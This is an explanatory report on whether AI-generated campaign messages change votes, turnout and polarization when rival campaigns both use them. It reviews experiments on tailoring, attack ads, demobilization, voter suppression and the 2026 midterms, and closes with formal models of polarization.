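Like the British experiments with 77,000 people, other tests of AI-written messages have found little benefit from tailoring them. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 use each participant's personal data to write them a political message on the spot. These messages persuaded people, but not detectably more than messages written for everyone. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of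 political persuasion using AI*, reached a similar conclusion about tailoring and found no clear advantage for messages that drew people into an exchange.

A campaign's data may be more useful for choosing whom to contact. In Ohio and North Carolina in 2016, the canvassing group that worked with Kalla and Broockman used early experiments to identify voters who seemed persuadable and concentrated on them. The results suggest that this won some votes near Election Day, when ordinary canvassing did not. This evidence is weaker than the rest of the study's because the group did not choose these voters at random. Few campaigns can also afford to run large experiments first.

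AI may also be more persuasive when aimed at opponents. Among participants in the 2026 British study who initially opposed the position they were discussing, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. Lin and colleagues found that their chatbots strengthened existing supporters' preferences only slightly. However, campaigns would find it hard to get opponents to talk to a chatbot.

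### When rival messages cancel out

Cancellation occurs when both campaigns' messages change votes but the changes offset each other, leaving the vote margin as it would have been if neither campaign had sent any. A campaign that stops sending messages in this situation loses votes to its rival. Messages that persuade nobody also leave the margin unchanged, but a campaign can save money by stopping them without losing votes.

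To find out which is happening, researchers can send one side's message to randomly chosen voters. If messages work but normally cancel out, the voters who received the extra message should move toward its sponsor. Kalla and Broockman found that the messages had no average effect, and they use this reasoning to argue that cancellation can't explain that result. The rival campaign did not know which voters were in the experiment, so it could not have answered the message for those voters alone.

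Competition could still have contributed to that result in another way. Voters may have heard so much from both sides that further messages had no effect, even if earlier ones had worked. Kalla and Broockman doubt that too much canvassing was the reason, since most voters in the races they studied received no other persuasive visit at home. But their own explanation, that voters already know the arguments by autumn, also depends partly on both sides having made those arguments.

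Television provides better evidence that messages can work and still offset each other. In *Political Advertising and Election Results* (2018), Jörg Spenkuch and David Toniatti compared neighboring counties that saw different amounts of advertising in the 2004 to 2012 presidential elections because they belonged to different television markets. The total number of ads had almost no effect on turnout, but a one-standard-deviation increase in one party's advertising advantage raised its lead in vote share by about half a percentage point. This fits the idea that the two sides' ads offset each other, since equal increases would leave neither party with a larger advantage. But the ads seem to have worked mainly by changing which party's supporters turned out, so the study does not show that persuasive messages cancel out.

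The results for online ads differ. Before the 2020 presidential election, Hunt Allcott and colleagues removed political ads from the feeds of randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users for six weeks. They found no detectable effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates. That result alone could mean either that the two sides' ads canceled out or that they did nothing. But campaigns had aimed most presidential ads at their own supporters, so removing them mainly took Democratic ads away from Democrats and Republican ads away from Republicans. If the ads had worked, the two groups should have moved in opposite directions. Neither moved detectably, which suggests that the ads, many of which were fundraising appeals, had little effect to cancel.

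Nobody appears to have published the direct test for AI, in which the same voters hear from both sides' chatbots and researchers then measure their choice of candidate. In the closest experiment, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI models argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The models could raise belief as well as lower it, and later corrections reversed the increase, so people persuaded by one conversation can still be persuaded by the other side. But a false theory is easier to refute than a candidate's platform, and the two sides did not compete for the same person's vote.

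A campaign could also respond to a rival's chatbot by attacking it as biased, without using one of its own. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested ChatGPT's ability to correct people's misconceptions about economics and found it less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased. If warning voters that a campaign's bot is biased had a similar effect, the rival could cancel some of the bot's influence without having to persuade voters of anything else.

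### Equal reach, quality, audience and timing

Suppose 100,000 people vote, a fixed share of the people each campaign reaches switch to it from its rival, and the two campaigns' effects are additive. Each switch changes the margin by two votes.

| Voters reached by A and B | Share who switch | Voters A wins | Voters B wins | Change in A's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% and 25% | 1% for both | 250 | 250 | 0 |
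| 30% and 20% | 1% for both | 300 | 200 | +200 |
| 30% and 20% | 2% for both | 600 | 400 | +400 |
| 30% and 20% | 1% for A, 1.5% for B | 300 | 300 | 0 |

In the second row, both campaigns' messages are equally persuasive, but the margin still moves by 200 votes in A's favor because A reaches more people. If a new tool makes both campaigns twice as persuasive, A's advantage doubles. As with unequal budgets in the worked model, equal access to AI can help the side that already has more phone numbers, volunteers or money for ads. Reach may well matter more than persuasiveness, since Hackenburg and colleagues note that online content varies far more in how many people see it than in how much it persuades each viewer.

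The result is the same if the two audiences overlap. If each campaign chose its audience at random, 6% of voters would hear from both. If none of these voters changed their minds, A would win 240 voters (1% of the 24,000 who heard only from A) and B would win 140 (1% of the 14,000 who heard only from B). The difference is still 100 voters, so the margin still changes by 200.

B can make up for a smaller reach with better messages, as in the last row, where its messages are 1.5 times as persuasive. Differences of this kind are plausible because some models persuade better than others. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven leading models in two experiments with 19,145 people. Overall, the models were more persuasive than standard campaign ads. Anthropic's models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the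 least.

The same model might persuade better for one side than for the other. In the American experiment by Lin and colleagues, the pro-Harris chatbot moved opposing voters more than twice as far as the pro-Trump one. If each campaign had used its chatbot on the same number of opposing voters, Harris would have gained, all else being equal. The difference could reflect the candidates, the voters or the information the models had learned, and it might not recur in another election. A developer could also block its model from arguing for some positions. In the conspiracy experiments, the model GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the theories. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that if rivals depend on the same few AI companies, those companies could tilt a contest in this way even though both sides have equal access.

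The two campaigns' messages cancel out only if they reach equally persuadable voters. If campaign A talks to campaign B's supporters while B talks only to its own, B may gain very little from the same number of conversations. Where the voters live also matters. If A wins over 200 voters in one legislative district and B wins over 200 in another, the statewide margin stays the same, but both seats could change hands.

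Finally, the messages need similar timing because their effects fade. Suppose both campaigns reach 20,000 voters and persuade 1% of them to switch sides, but A does so a month before the election and B on the last day. If a third of A's effect lasts until election day, A keeps about 67 of its 200 new voters, while B keeps all 200, and B's margin improves by about 267 votes. But the later campaign doesn't always have the advantage. In the field experiments, messages that worked in summer often failed in the final weeks, when voters had made up their minds. Early voting also lets a campaign gain some votes before the effect of its messages fades.

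Even if all these conditions held, the messages might still change voters. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment in which AI tried to either strengthen or weaken people's views on issues such as housing and immigration. The AI made people less confident in their views, for up to 21 days, but did not make them more confident. If the same were true of views about candidates, a voter who talked to both campaigns' chatbots would lose confidence in their candidate after talking to the opponent's chatbot, and their own candidate's chatbot would not restore it. The margin could stay at zero while supporters on both sides became less sure of their choice.

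## Whether attack messages win votes or keep people at home

A voter who has lost confidence in a candidate can stay at home instead of switching to the rival. Staying at home takes less effort, and the candidate still loses a vote. Some campaigners hope their attacks will keep the other side's supporters at home. Critics of negative campaigning worry more broadly that attacks from both sides put people off voting altogether. Political scientists have argued about both possibilities since the early 1990s.

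### The demobilization argument

The argument that attacks win elections by keeping people at home has three premises:

- An attack makes the target's supporters think less of their candidate.
- Some of those supporters then abstain, instead of switching sides or voting as before.
- The attack keeps fewer of the sponsor's own supporters at home.

An attacker gains more by persuading the target's supporters to switch sides than by keeping them at home, and persuasion need not lower turnout. If the attack keeps as many of the attacker's own supporters at home as the target's, turnout falls and the attacker gains nothing.

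Evidence that attacks damage their targets is mixed. Notre Dame's Mendoza College of Business describes an experiment in which students watched real ads from the 2004 presidential race between George W. Bush and John Kerry. After seeing an attack on their own candidate, 13.8% moved closer to his opponent on a seven-point scale, but another 13.8% became firmer supporters of their candidate. Only 3.3% became less supportive of their own candidate after seeing attack ads he ran. The shifts among the target's supporters roughly canceled out, so the ads would have been more useful to a campaign that knew in advance which of those supporters would waver.

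Soubeyran gives a reason to expect attacks to make voters abstain rather than switch. To switch, a voter has to believe both that their preferred candidate doesn't deserve their vote and that the rival does, while the first belief alone can keep them at home. But many people vote mainly to stop a party they dislike, so they may still turn out even if an attack lowers their opinion of their own candidate.

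### General and differential demobilization

Demobilization can lower turnout on both sides (general demobilization), but it changes the vote margin only if turnout falls more on one side than on the other (differential demobilization).

Suppose A and B each have 50,000 supporters who would otherwise vote, and nobody switches sides. The table shows the effect of several invented attacks.

| Attacks | A's supporters who stay home | B's supporters who stay home | Votes cast | A's margin |
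|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A attacks, mainly discouraging B's side | 500 | 2,000 | 97,500 | +1,500 |
| Only A attacks, discouraging both sides equally | 1,250 | 1,250 | 97,500 | 0 |
| Both attack, equally effectively | 2,500 | 2,500 | 95,000 | 0 |
| Both attack, A more effectively | 1,500 | 2,500 | 96,000 | +1,000 |

Turnout is the same in the top two rows, although the attack helps the attacker in only one of them. Total turnout is therefore not evidence of whether an attack worked, because an attack can discourage one side's voters while motivating the other's.

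If two equally effective campaigns both used AI to make their attacks twice as discouraging, 10,000 people would stay at home instead of 5,000, and the margin would still be zero.

### The dispute of the 1990s

In *Does Attack Advertising Demobilize the Electorate?*, Ansolabehere, Iyengar and colleagues (1994) showed people a news broadcast that contained a campaign ad, and varied the ad's tone while keeping its sound and pictures otherwise the same. Seeing the negative version lowered people's intention to vote by 5%. It also weakened their political efficacy, the belief that ordinary people can influence politics.

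This design isolates tone well, but it measured whether people intended to vote just after watching, not whether they voted. It also compared negative ads with positive ones, so the gap could arise because negative ads discouraged people from voting, because positive ads encouraged them, or both.

The researchers then looked for the same pattern in the 1992 Senate elections and found lower turnout where campaigns were more negative. Ansolabehere and Iyengar classified the campaigns as positive in 12 states, mixed in 6 and negative in 15. The positive states, which included Alaska, Idaho and both Dakotas, held only 13% of the country's voting-age population, compared with 62% for the negative states. Turnout in small states may differ from turnout in large ones for reasons unrelated to advertising. North Dakota, for example, does not require voters to register. Statistical adjustments can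 account for some of these differences, but there were too few races to account for them all.

In *Negative Campaign Advertising*, Wattenberg and Brians (1999) used national surveys from the 1992 and 1996 elections to dispute the finding that negative ads lower turnout. People who remembered negative presidential ads were more likely to vote. This evidence has its own weakness, since people who follow politics closely are more likely both to remember ads and to vote.

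Other studies from the same years reached different conclusions. As Soubeyran recounts, Finkel and Geer found no effect on turnout in presidential elections from 1960 to 1992. Kahn and Kenney found that in the 1990 Senate elections, useful criticism encouraged people to vote while mudslinging kept them away. If their distinction is right, a chatbot that makes detailed, relevant criticisms might raise turnout even though its messages are attacks.

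Ansolabehere and colleagues replied in 1999 with a new analysis of survey and election data and maintained that all their evidence still showed that negative ads reduce turnout. A database of replications lists this as a successful replication of the original study, but it is not independent support because members of the original team carried it out.

Soubeyran suggested that the studies might disagree because they covered different electorates. In his model, each voter either votes for their favorite candidate or stays home. Voters are less likely to turn out when their favorite promotes less or the rival attacks more. He assumes that voters' sensitivities to promotion and attack add up to 1, so β, the sensitivity to attack, equals the share of its budget that each campaign spends on attacks.

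In the model, turnout falls as attacks increase only when β is between about 0.16 and 0.84. Turnout is 53.3% in a state where β is 0.25, for example, and 46.7% in one where β is 0.75. But turnout rises from 52.5% to 53.7% when β goes from 0.05 to 0.15. A study of electorates with middling values of β would therefore find that negative campaigns go with low turnout, a study of those with very low or very high values would find the reverse, and a study covering all values might find no relationship.

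However, the rise at the two ends depends on Soubeyran's arbitrary choice to set each campaign's budget at 1. Spending on attacks is then a fraction, and raising a fraction to a higher power makes it smaller, so greater sensitivity can reduce the force of an attack in his formula. With budgets of 2, turnout would fall across nearly the whole range, from about 0.04 to 0.96. His general point that the effect of tone on turnout can differ between electorates still holds, but the particular boundaries mean little.

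If AI lets both campaigns do ten times as much with the same money, the effect in the same formula is like raising both budgets from 1 to 10. Turnout then rises from 51.5% to 62.7% if β is 0.4, but falls from 48.5% to 37.3% if β is 0.6. Changes this large are unrealistic, but it is plausible that the direction depends on which kind of message voters respond to more strongly when both sides send many more of both kinds.

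### What the studies show when combined

In *The Effects of Negative Political Campaigns*, Lau, Sigelman and Rovner (2007) combined 111 studies with 294 findings in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. The studies had been published or presented by 2006, and there were more than twice as many as for an earlier version in 1999. They converted each result to a common scale and gave more weight to larger samples. Every finding compared a negative ad or campaign with one that was positive, neutral or at least less negative.

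"The Effects of Negative Political Campaigns: A Meta-Analytic Reassessment" (2007) found no reliable evidence that negative campaigning wins votes or lowers turnout. It did find that negative campaigning slightly reduces people's trust in government and their sense that they can influence politics, and may slightly worsen the public mood. Two campaigns that attack each other could therefore both gain nothing and leave voters somewhat more distrustful, even if turnout didn't fall.

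Attacks did seem easier to remember than positive messages. The average difference across 21 findings was 0.28 standard deviations, a moderate effect, although its statistical significance depended on how the researchers adjusted the data. Attacks also raised knowledge about the campaign, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. This may help explain why practitioners believe in them. A campaign that scored its ads by how well people remember them would therefore tend to choose attacks without winning more votes.

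Public discussion of negative ads and turnout was far more confident than the research. Lau and colleagues cite Brooks's survey of 186 newspaper and magazine articles from 2000 to 2005 that linked the two. Of these articles, 65% concluded that negative ads depress turnout and only 6% that they might raise it.

An average effect near zero can hide opposite effects on different groups of voters. The columnist Steven Pearlstein suggested in 2012 that attacks keep moderates and independents at home while bringing out the extremes, which changes who votes but not how many. *Is Negative Campaigning Demobilizing the Middle?* (2012), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, noted that attacks seemed to stimulate partisans and put off independents in the meta-analysis. However, only nine studies had tested this, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

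Landi and Yip (2006), in *Campaign Tactics and Citizens’ Electoral Decisions*, found nearly the opposite. In their analysis, a more negative tone increased turnout among independents but not among partisans, and the amount of campaigning mattered more than its tone. Because the results conflict, the claim that attacks keep independents from voting is still a guess.

### Attacks that arrive after a voter has chosen

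Yanna Krupnikov (2011), in *When Does Negativity Demobilize?*, argued that earlier studies had overlooked timing. While people are still choosing between candidates, criticism helps them decide, and they don't yet have a favorite it could put them off. Once they have chosen, they still have to decide whether to vote, and an attack can discourage them only if it targets the candidate they chose.

Negative messages should therefore lower turnout only when they reach voters who have already chosen a candidate and attack that candidate. Krupnikov tested this with data from the 2004 presidential campaign and from presidential elections between 1976 and 2000, and both analyses supported it. A study that doesn't separate early attacks from late ones, or decided voters from undecided ones, could easily miss the effect.

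Her evidence comes from observing campaigns rather than assigning messages at random, so something else about the late weeks of a campaign could explain the result. People who choose a candidate earliest meet the theory's conditions for the longest time, but many of them are loyal partisans who vote in every election. A campaign's best targets would therefore be people who have made up their minds but don't vote regularly.

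The theory fits the tendency of campaigns to attack late. It also implies that late attacks by both sides would discourage some supporters of each, lowering turnout on both sides. A campaign that knew which voters had just decided could gain an advantage over its rival by timing its attacks to reach them at that point. The text bots that ask voters about their preferences could supply that information, but nobody appears to have tested whether campaigns can use it this way.

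### Does an attack discourage the sponsor's own side?

Real campaigns rarely let researchers randomize the tone of their messages. Arceneaux and Nickerson (2010), in *Comparing Positive and Negative Campaign Messages*, persuaded two campaigns to allow it and detected no difference between the effects of positive and negative messages on turnout or vote preference.

For *Negative campaigning, fundraising, and voter turnout* (2016), Barton, Castillo and Petrie worked with two Democratic candidates for a county legislature. In June 2010, five months before the election, the candidates mailed letters to their own party's voters. Some voters received a letter about the candidate's qualifications, others received one about the opponent's faults, and a control group received nothing. Twenty-four voters in another area had already rated the letters and agreed on which were positive and which were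 negative.

Turnout was 3.8 percentage points higher among people who received the negative letter than among those who received the positive one. Tone had no detectable effect on fundraising. The donation rate was 0.7% for the negative letter and 0.9% for the positive one.

Compared with sending no letter, the negative letter did not raise turnout by a statistically significant amount in either district. The gap between the two letter groups arose largely because people who received the positive letter voted less than people who received nothing, a difference that was significant in one district. It is hard to see why a letter about a candidate's qualifications would keep supporters at home five months later. The groups had voted at similar rates in four previous elections, which makes a faulty comparison less likely, but chance could still explain some of the result.

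The experiment supports the premise that an attack need not keep the sponsor's own supporters at home. It did not test the other half of the argument, which concerns the opponent's supporters, because the candidates sent them nothing. Experiments with donors and partisans also provide little evidence about backlash among undecided voters, who abandoned the attacking candidate in large numbers in the Castelgufo experiment.

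### Tone in whole campaigns

Testing a single letter or ad cannot show what happens when two campaigns send millions of messages for months. Studying whole campaigns is also difficult, because campaigns advertise most where the race is close, and people vote more in close races anyway. Researchers who simply compared places with more and fewer ads would credit the ads with turnout they didn't cause.

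*Disentangling the Effects of Ad Tone on Voter Turnout and Candidate Choice* (Gordon, Lovett and colleagues, 2023) estimates the effects of ad tone in the 2000 and 2004 presidential elections, using factors that affected how much campaigns advertised but should not have affected voters directly. According to Business Insider's *The negative or positive tone of political ads*, the data covered television ads in 75 media markets from September to November. Negative ads were better at shifting the two candidates' relative vote shares, and positive ads were better at raising turnout.

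They also simulated the 2000 election with different ads. Actual turnout was 50.4%, but it would have been 52.4% with only positive ads and 48.8% with only negative ads. Removing every positive ad also removes whatever encouragement those ads gave, so the all-negative figure does not necessarily mean that attacks drive people away. The explanation makes no difference to a citizen who cares about turnout, but it matters to a campaign whether attacks lower turnout or merely fail to raise it.

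These results give candidates a reason to vary their tone from place to place. Suppose an ad brings 1,000 extra people to the polls. If 80% of them support the sponsor, the sponsor's margin improves by 600 votes, but if they are evenly divided, it does not change. A candidate would therefore promote themselves in strongholds and attack their opponent elsewhere. If both candidates did this, voters in lopsided areas would see promotion from the stronger side and attacks from the weaker one, while those in evenly divided areas would see attacks from both. Turnout might then fall most where the race was closest.

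Other studies of whole campaigns disagree about whether attack ads help the candidates who run them. *Going positive* (Malloy and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2016) accounted for how each campaign reacts to the other's decisions and found that running attack ads never helped a candidate, whereas positive ads could increase the winning margin. *Estimating the Persuasive Effects of Advertising in Presidential Primary Elections* (Bird and Peress, 2025) found that positive and negative ads both won votes in primaries from 2000 to 2016, and that negative ads won more.

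According to Bird and Peress, an extra 1,000 rating points of positive advertising in the 2000 Democratic primary between Al Gore and Bill Bradley was worth about 1.5 percentage points of the vote to either man. The same amount of attack advertising was worth more, about 2.6 points when aimed at Gore and 2.5 when aimed at Bradley.

A candidate can gain vote share without changing anyone's mind. If candidates A and B have 500 voters each and an attack keeps 50 of B's voters at home, A's share rises from 50% to 52.6% even though A gains no votes. Researchers who look only at vote share cannot distinguish persuasion from a larger drop in turnout among one side's supporters, so Gordon and colleagues estimated the two effects together.

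*The Impact of Citizens United* (2024) offers evidence that more negative advertising can accompany lower turnout. It examines states whose bans on independent political spending ended after a 2010 Supreme Court decision. The share of attack ads rose by 5.5 percentage points, and county turnout fell by 3.5 to 5 points in states that had banned only corporate spending. Republican candidates for governor gained 7 to 11 points in vote share, so any demobilization may have been greater among their opponents' supporters.

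In the states that had banned only corporate spending, television campaign advertising also grew by more than 29 hours on average, and the Republican share of ads rose by 16 percentage points. Voters heard more from one side as well as more criticism, so the study is better evidence about the effects of one party gaining an advertising advantage than about attacks between two equal rivals.

### A digital campaign aimed at 2 million people

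The largest experiment on digital ads and turnout took place during the 2020 presidential election. In *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment shows how digital advertising affects voter turnout*, Minali Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) evaluated an $8.9 million program of social media ads meant to turn people against Donald Trump and toward Joe Biden. The ads ran for eight months in five battleground states and targeted persuadable voters who knew relatively little about politics. The researchers withheld the ads from a random control group and checked public records to see who had voted.

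The program had no detectable effect on average turnout. But turnout rose by 0.4 percentage points among people predicted to lean toward Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those predicted to lean toward Trump. The difference of 0.7 points was statistically significant, but the fall among Trump leaners was not significant by itself. The evidence that the ads affected the two groups differently is therefore stronger than the evidence that they kept anyone at home.

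This is differential mobilization, and the effect is small. If 1 million people on each side had received the ads, Biden would have gained 4,000 votes from higher turnout and Trump would have lost 3,000, a change of 7,000 in the margin. Biden won Arizona by about 10,500 votes, so an effect of this size could matter in a very close state, but these votes would have been spread over five states. An equally effective program for Trump would have canceled the change in the margin and left turnout slightly higher, by 1,000 votes on each side.

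The experiment tested a whole ad program rather than the effect of tone, and most of its ads predate generative AI, but it is still a useful benchmark. To substantially reduce turnout through online ads, AI would have to be far more effective than a well-funded campaign that ran for eight months.

Optimization software can use data on actual turnout, unlike vote choice, because whether a person voted is public record. Some states update their lists of early voters daily. A campaign could send different attacks to random groups of the opponent's supporters, see within days which group was voting least, and send that group's attack to the opponent's other supporters. If the effects were as small as those in 2020, the campaign would need very large groups to distinguish a message's effect from chance. In an exploratory analysis, Aggarwal and colleagues found the strongest differences between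 Biden and Trump leaners in early voting.

### Criticism and voter suppression

A message that criticizes a candidate can discourage that candidate's supporters, but it leaves the decision to them and contains no false information about the election itself. Suppression messages tell people not to vote, or mislead them about when, where or how to vote. Someone given a false voting date can miss the election without changing their opinion of either candidate.

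Under the distinction used here, a message meant to keep people at home can still be criticism. Shortly before the 2016 election, a senior official in Trump's campaign told Bloomberg Businessweek that the campaign had three "voter suppression operations" under way, aimed at idealistic white liberals, young women and African Americans. One message for Black voters used Hillary Clinton's 1996 remark about "super predators." The campaign wanted those voters to stay at home, but the message was criticism because it quoted something Clinton had said.

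Other messages in 2016 were plainly attempts to suppress votes. Some social media posts falsely told Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text message. Russia's Internet Research Agency, posing as American activists, urged Black voters to boycott the election. It also promoted the third-party candidate Jill Stein, which is harder to classify as suppression because people who vote for Stein are still voting.

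For *The Stealth Media?* (2018), Young Mie Kim of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and her colleagues used a browser tool to record the Facebook ads that 9,519 volunteers saw during the last six weeks of the 2016 campaign, about 5 million ads in all. Such records show who received an ad, which public ad archives usually cannot.

In later work, Kim and colleagues matched participants with turnout records. They found that suppression ads disproportionately reached nonwhite voters in battleground states, and that people who saw them were less likely to vote than similar people who did not. Advertisers and Facebook's software had chosen who saw the ads, so the people they reached may have been less likely to vote even without them. The study therefore provides strong evidence of the targeting but only suggests that the ads reduced turnout.

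AI has already been used to discourage people from voting. Two days before New Hampshire's primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call in which an AI imitation of Biden's voice urged Democrats to save their vote for November. Voting in the primary would not have stopped anyone from voting in November. Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, said he wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI. Federal regulators fined him $6 million, though a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025. No one knows how many people stayed home because of the calls.

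Competition offers less protection against voter suppression than against ordinary criticism. A candidate under attack can answer with a defense or a counterattack, but correcting a false election date doesn't help a voter who has already missed the election. If both sides misled each other's supporters equally well, the margin would stay the same, but everyone they deceived would lose their vote.

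### Turnout in the 2026 midterms

High turnout in the 2026 midterms suggests that AI-made attacks did not keep large numbers of Americans at home. Preliminary figures from the University of Florida Election Lab, reported by the Washington Post and quoted in Political Wire's *Historic Voter Turnout Powered Democrats’ Blue Wave* (2026), put turnout at 49% of eligible Americans. That was the second-highest midterm rate since 1914, behind only 2018. The League of Women Voters (2026) put the total at about 124.3 million ballots, compared with about 112 million in 2022.

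The UF Election Lab's *2026 General Election Turnout* (2026) explains that these turnout rates are the ballots counted divided by the estimated number of people eligible to vote, which excludes noncitizens and, depending on state law, people with felony convictions. Estimates change as states finish counting. *Americans Turned Out to Vote in the Midterms* (Bach, 2018) reported turnout of 49.2% for the 2018 election, while recent accounts give 50%. *University of Florida Election Lab Posts Estimates of Turnout in Each State* (Winger, 2026) noted that the state figures for 2026 were still tentative in mid-November.

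Midterm turnout was usually about 40% before 2018. If AI messages had lowered turnout by 10 percentage points in 2026, turnout without them would have been 59%, far above any midterm in the past century. A drop that large is therefore very unlikely. Voters did not stay away from the most heavily contested races either. Choi Ran (2026) reported on the Korean news site iNews24 that turnout averaged 52% in states with close Senate contests. Close contests attract both ads and voters, so this does not show that the ads raised turnout.

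The national turnout figure cannot rule out a smaller effect. One percentage point of the roughly 254 million eligible voters is about 2.5 million people. If AI messages had kept that many at home, turnout would have been 50% without them instead of 49%, and nobody would have noticed the difference from the total alone. The messages could equally have raised turnout by a point.

The high turnout has other possible explanations. Before the election, Jones (2026) reported in *Voter Engagement High for Midterms* that Americans' attention to the campaign and enthusiasm about voting were high by historical standards. Choi cites experts who attributed the turnout to strong feelings about Trump on both sides and anger about the economy, the Iran war and fuel prices. These factors probably had a much larger effect than any new advertising tool, and they affected every state at once, so no region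 provides a clean comparison.

High total turnout also does not mean that both sides turned out equally. NPR's *These two voter turnout trends explain what happened across the South* (2026) compared turnout in 2026 with turnout in the 2024 presidential election in six southern states. It fell by 19% in counties won by Kamala Harris and by 26% in those won by Donald Trump. In North Carolina, the Republican Senate candidate, Michael Whatley, received 1.25 million fewer votes than Trump had in 2024, a drop of about 43%, and lost by 20 points.

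Republicans had made most of the visible AI advertising, but the data can't show that it discouraged their own supporters. Supporters of a president's party often lose interest in midterms, and some of the missing Republican voters may have switched sides instead of staying at home. On the Democratic side, the Brennan Center, a research and advocacy group, found that turnout in some counties with nonwhite majorities was up to 10 points higher than in 2022. The center suggested that voters there were angry about a Supreme Court ruling that weakened the Voting Rights Act, as quoted in Political Wire's *Surprising Turnout Rates in 2026 Midterms* (2026).

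To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would need to withhold the messages from randomly chosen voters and check turnout records afterward, as Aggarwal and colleagues did in 2020. They would also need to compare AI-made attacks with human-written ones, since otherwise they would measure the effect of attacks in general. To learn what happens when both campaigns use AI, they would need two rivals in the same race to cooperate.

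## Whether better persuasion tools on both sides increase polarization

Two campaigns with equally good AI tools could make the country more divided without changing turnout or the vote margin. Researchers disagree about whether this is likely, partly because they mean different things by "polarization".

### Three kinds of polarization

Platform polarization is the distance between the policies that parties offer. Opinion polarization is division among voters over policy. Affective polarization is dislike of the opposing party's supporters and leaders. Surveys often measure it by asking people to rate each party from 0 to 10 and taking the difference. Someone who gives their own party 8 and the rival 2 has a gap of 6.

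Each kind of polarization can change without the others. Two parties could propose almost the same tax rate while their supporters detest each other, and a country could split evenly over daylight saving time without any ill feeling. *Mediatized Campaign Attacks Fuel Affective Polarization if Perceived as Negative* (Nai and Maier, 2023) argues that affective polarization is especially hard to reverse. People can bargain over a policy, but they are less willing to compromise with opponents they despise.

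### Why a government might want a divided public

*Polarization by Design* offers a theory of opinion polarization. In its simplest version, a single ruling elite needs majority support to enact a policy and can pay to change public opinion. The elite wants one of two policies, and events may change which one it wants from one period to the next. Large shifts in opinion cost disproportionately more than small ones.

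An evenly divided public suits this elite best, because it can get a majority for either policy by persuading very few people. A public that strongly supports today's policy would be hard to win over if the elite later wanted the other policy.

In an invented example, getting its preferred policy is worth 1 to the elite in each of two periods. Moving opinion by 20 percentage points also costs 1, and the cost rises with the square of the distance, so moving it by 10 points costs 0.25. The elite's preferred policy now has 60% support, but there is an even chance that the elite will want the other policy next period. If it does nothing now, it has an even chance of facing a cost of 0.25 later, so its expected cost is 0.125. If it instead reduces support for its current policy to 56.7%, the cost is about 0.03 now, with an even chance of about 0.11 more later, for an expected total of about 0.08.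 The elite therefore makes its own policy less popular but keeps majority support for it.

Cheaper persuasion encourages an elite to move opinion toward an even split. If the current policy had 80% support, the elite in the example would leave opinion alone, because reversing it later would cost more than the policy is worth. If persuasion cost a quarter as much, the elite would reduce that support to 70%. The paper proves that a lone elite never moves opinion away from an even split, even if it expects to rule indefinitely, and that opinion moves toward an even split faster when persuasion costs less.

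### When a rival will take over

In another version of the model, two elites take turns in power and always want opposite policies. An evenly divided public now helps the successor, which can win a majority for its own policy at almost no cost. The elite in power can prevent this by pushing opinion into what the paper calls a "semi-lock," so far to one side that reversing it would cost the successor more than the policy is worth.

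Suppose elite A governs first in the example, its policy has 60% support, and elite B governs next. If A does nothing, B can reverse the majority for 0.25 whenever it wants, so A gets nothing in the second period. If A raises support to 70%, reversing the majority would cost B as much as B would gain. A pays 0.25 for an even chance of getting a policy worth 1, an expected profit of 0.25. Because A expects a rival to take over, it makes the public more united, whereas a lone elite starting from the same 60% would make it more divided.

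The effect now depends on how much cheaper persuasion gets. If costs fell by 20%, A would need about 72% support to deter B. Reaching that level would still be worthwhile, so the public would become slightly more united. If costs fell by 75%, A would need 90% support. Reaching it would cost 0.56 for an expected gain of 0.50, so A would give up trying to deter B.

The paper uses numerical methods to study a longer contest of 600 periods. When persuasion is expensive, the elites often leave a fairly united public as it is. When it is cheap enough, neither elite can deter the other, and opinion converges on an even split. Between these extremes, whether polarization rises or falls depends on where opinion starts, how much is at stake and how predictable future events are. Competition therefore works against opinion polarization mainly when persuasion is expensive, and AI could make it cheap.

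These results apply better to governments than to campaigns. In the model, only the elite in power can change opinion, whereas rival campaigns send messages at the same time. The elites also alternate on a fixed schedule, so persuasion never decides who governs. In the model, an even split counts as maximum polarization even if everyone holds their opinion weakly, and dislike between the two sides is not included.

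### Parties that move apart to save money

Balart, Casas and colleagues (2025), in *Mobilization with polarization and campaign spending*, study platform polarization instead. In their model, two parties that care only about winning and about money first choose positions on a line from 0 to 1, then decide how much to spend on campaigning. Ideological voters always turn out and judge the parties mainly by their platforms. Impressionable voters turn out only if campaign spending mobilizes them, and the party that spends more wins a larger share of them. Voters become more ideological as the platforms move apart:

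share of ideological voters = z + (1 − z) × distance between platforms

Here z is the share who would be ideological even if both parties offered the same platform.

A party can win over more of the ideological voters by moving toward the center. But this brings the platforms closer together, which makes more voters impressionable and leads both parties to spend more on them. In equilibrium, both parties spend the same amount and each gets half of the impressionable voters, so the spending cancels out. The parties therefore stop short of the center to limit their spending.

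If a new tool makes both parties' spending more persuasive, they compete harder for impressionable voters and have more reason to move apart. The table shows what the model's formulas give when persuasiveness, t, doubles. Spending is a percentage of what winning is worth to a party. (In the paper's notation, the other values are z = 0.4, m = 0.2, α = 1 and β = 2.)

| Persuasiveness (t) | Distance between platforms | Spending per party | Turnout |
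|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 4.3% | 79% |
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 6.3% | 85% |

Each party still has a 50% chance of winning but spends more. If the platforms are already far apart, a more persuasive tool pushes them further apart but reduces spending, because few impressionable voters remain. Turnout rises in both cases. Tools that are better at mobilizing voters also increase platform polarization and turnout.

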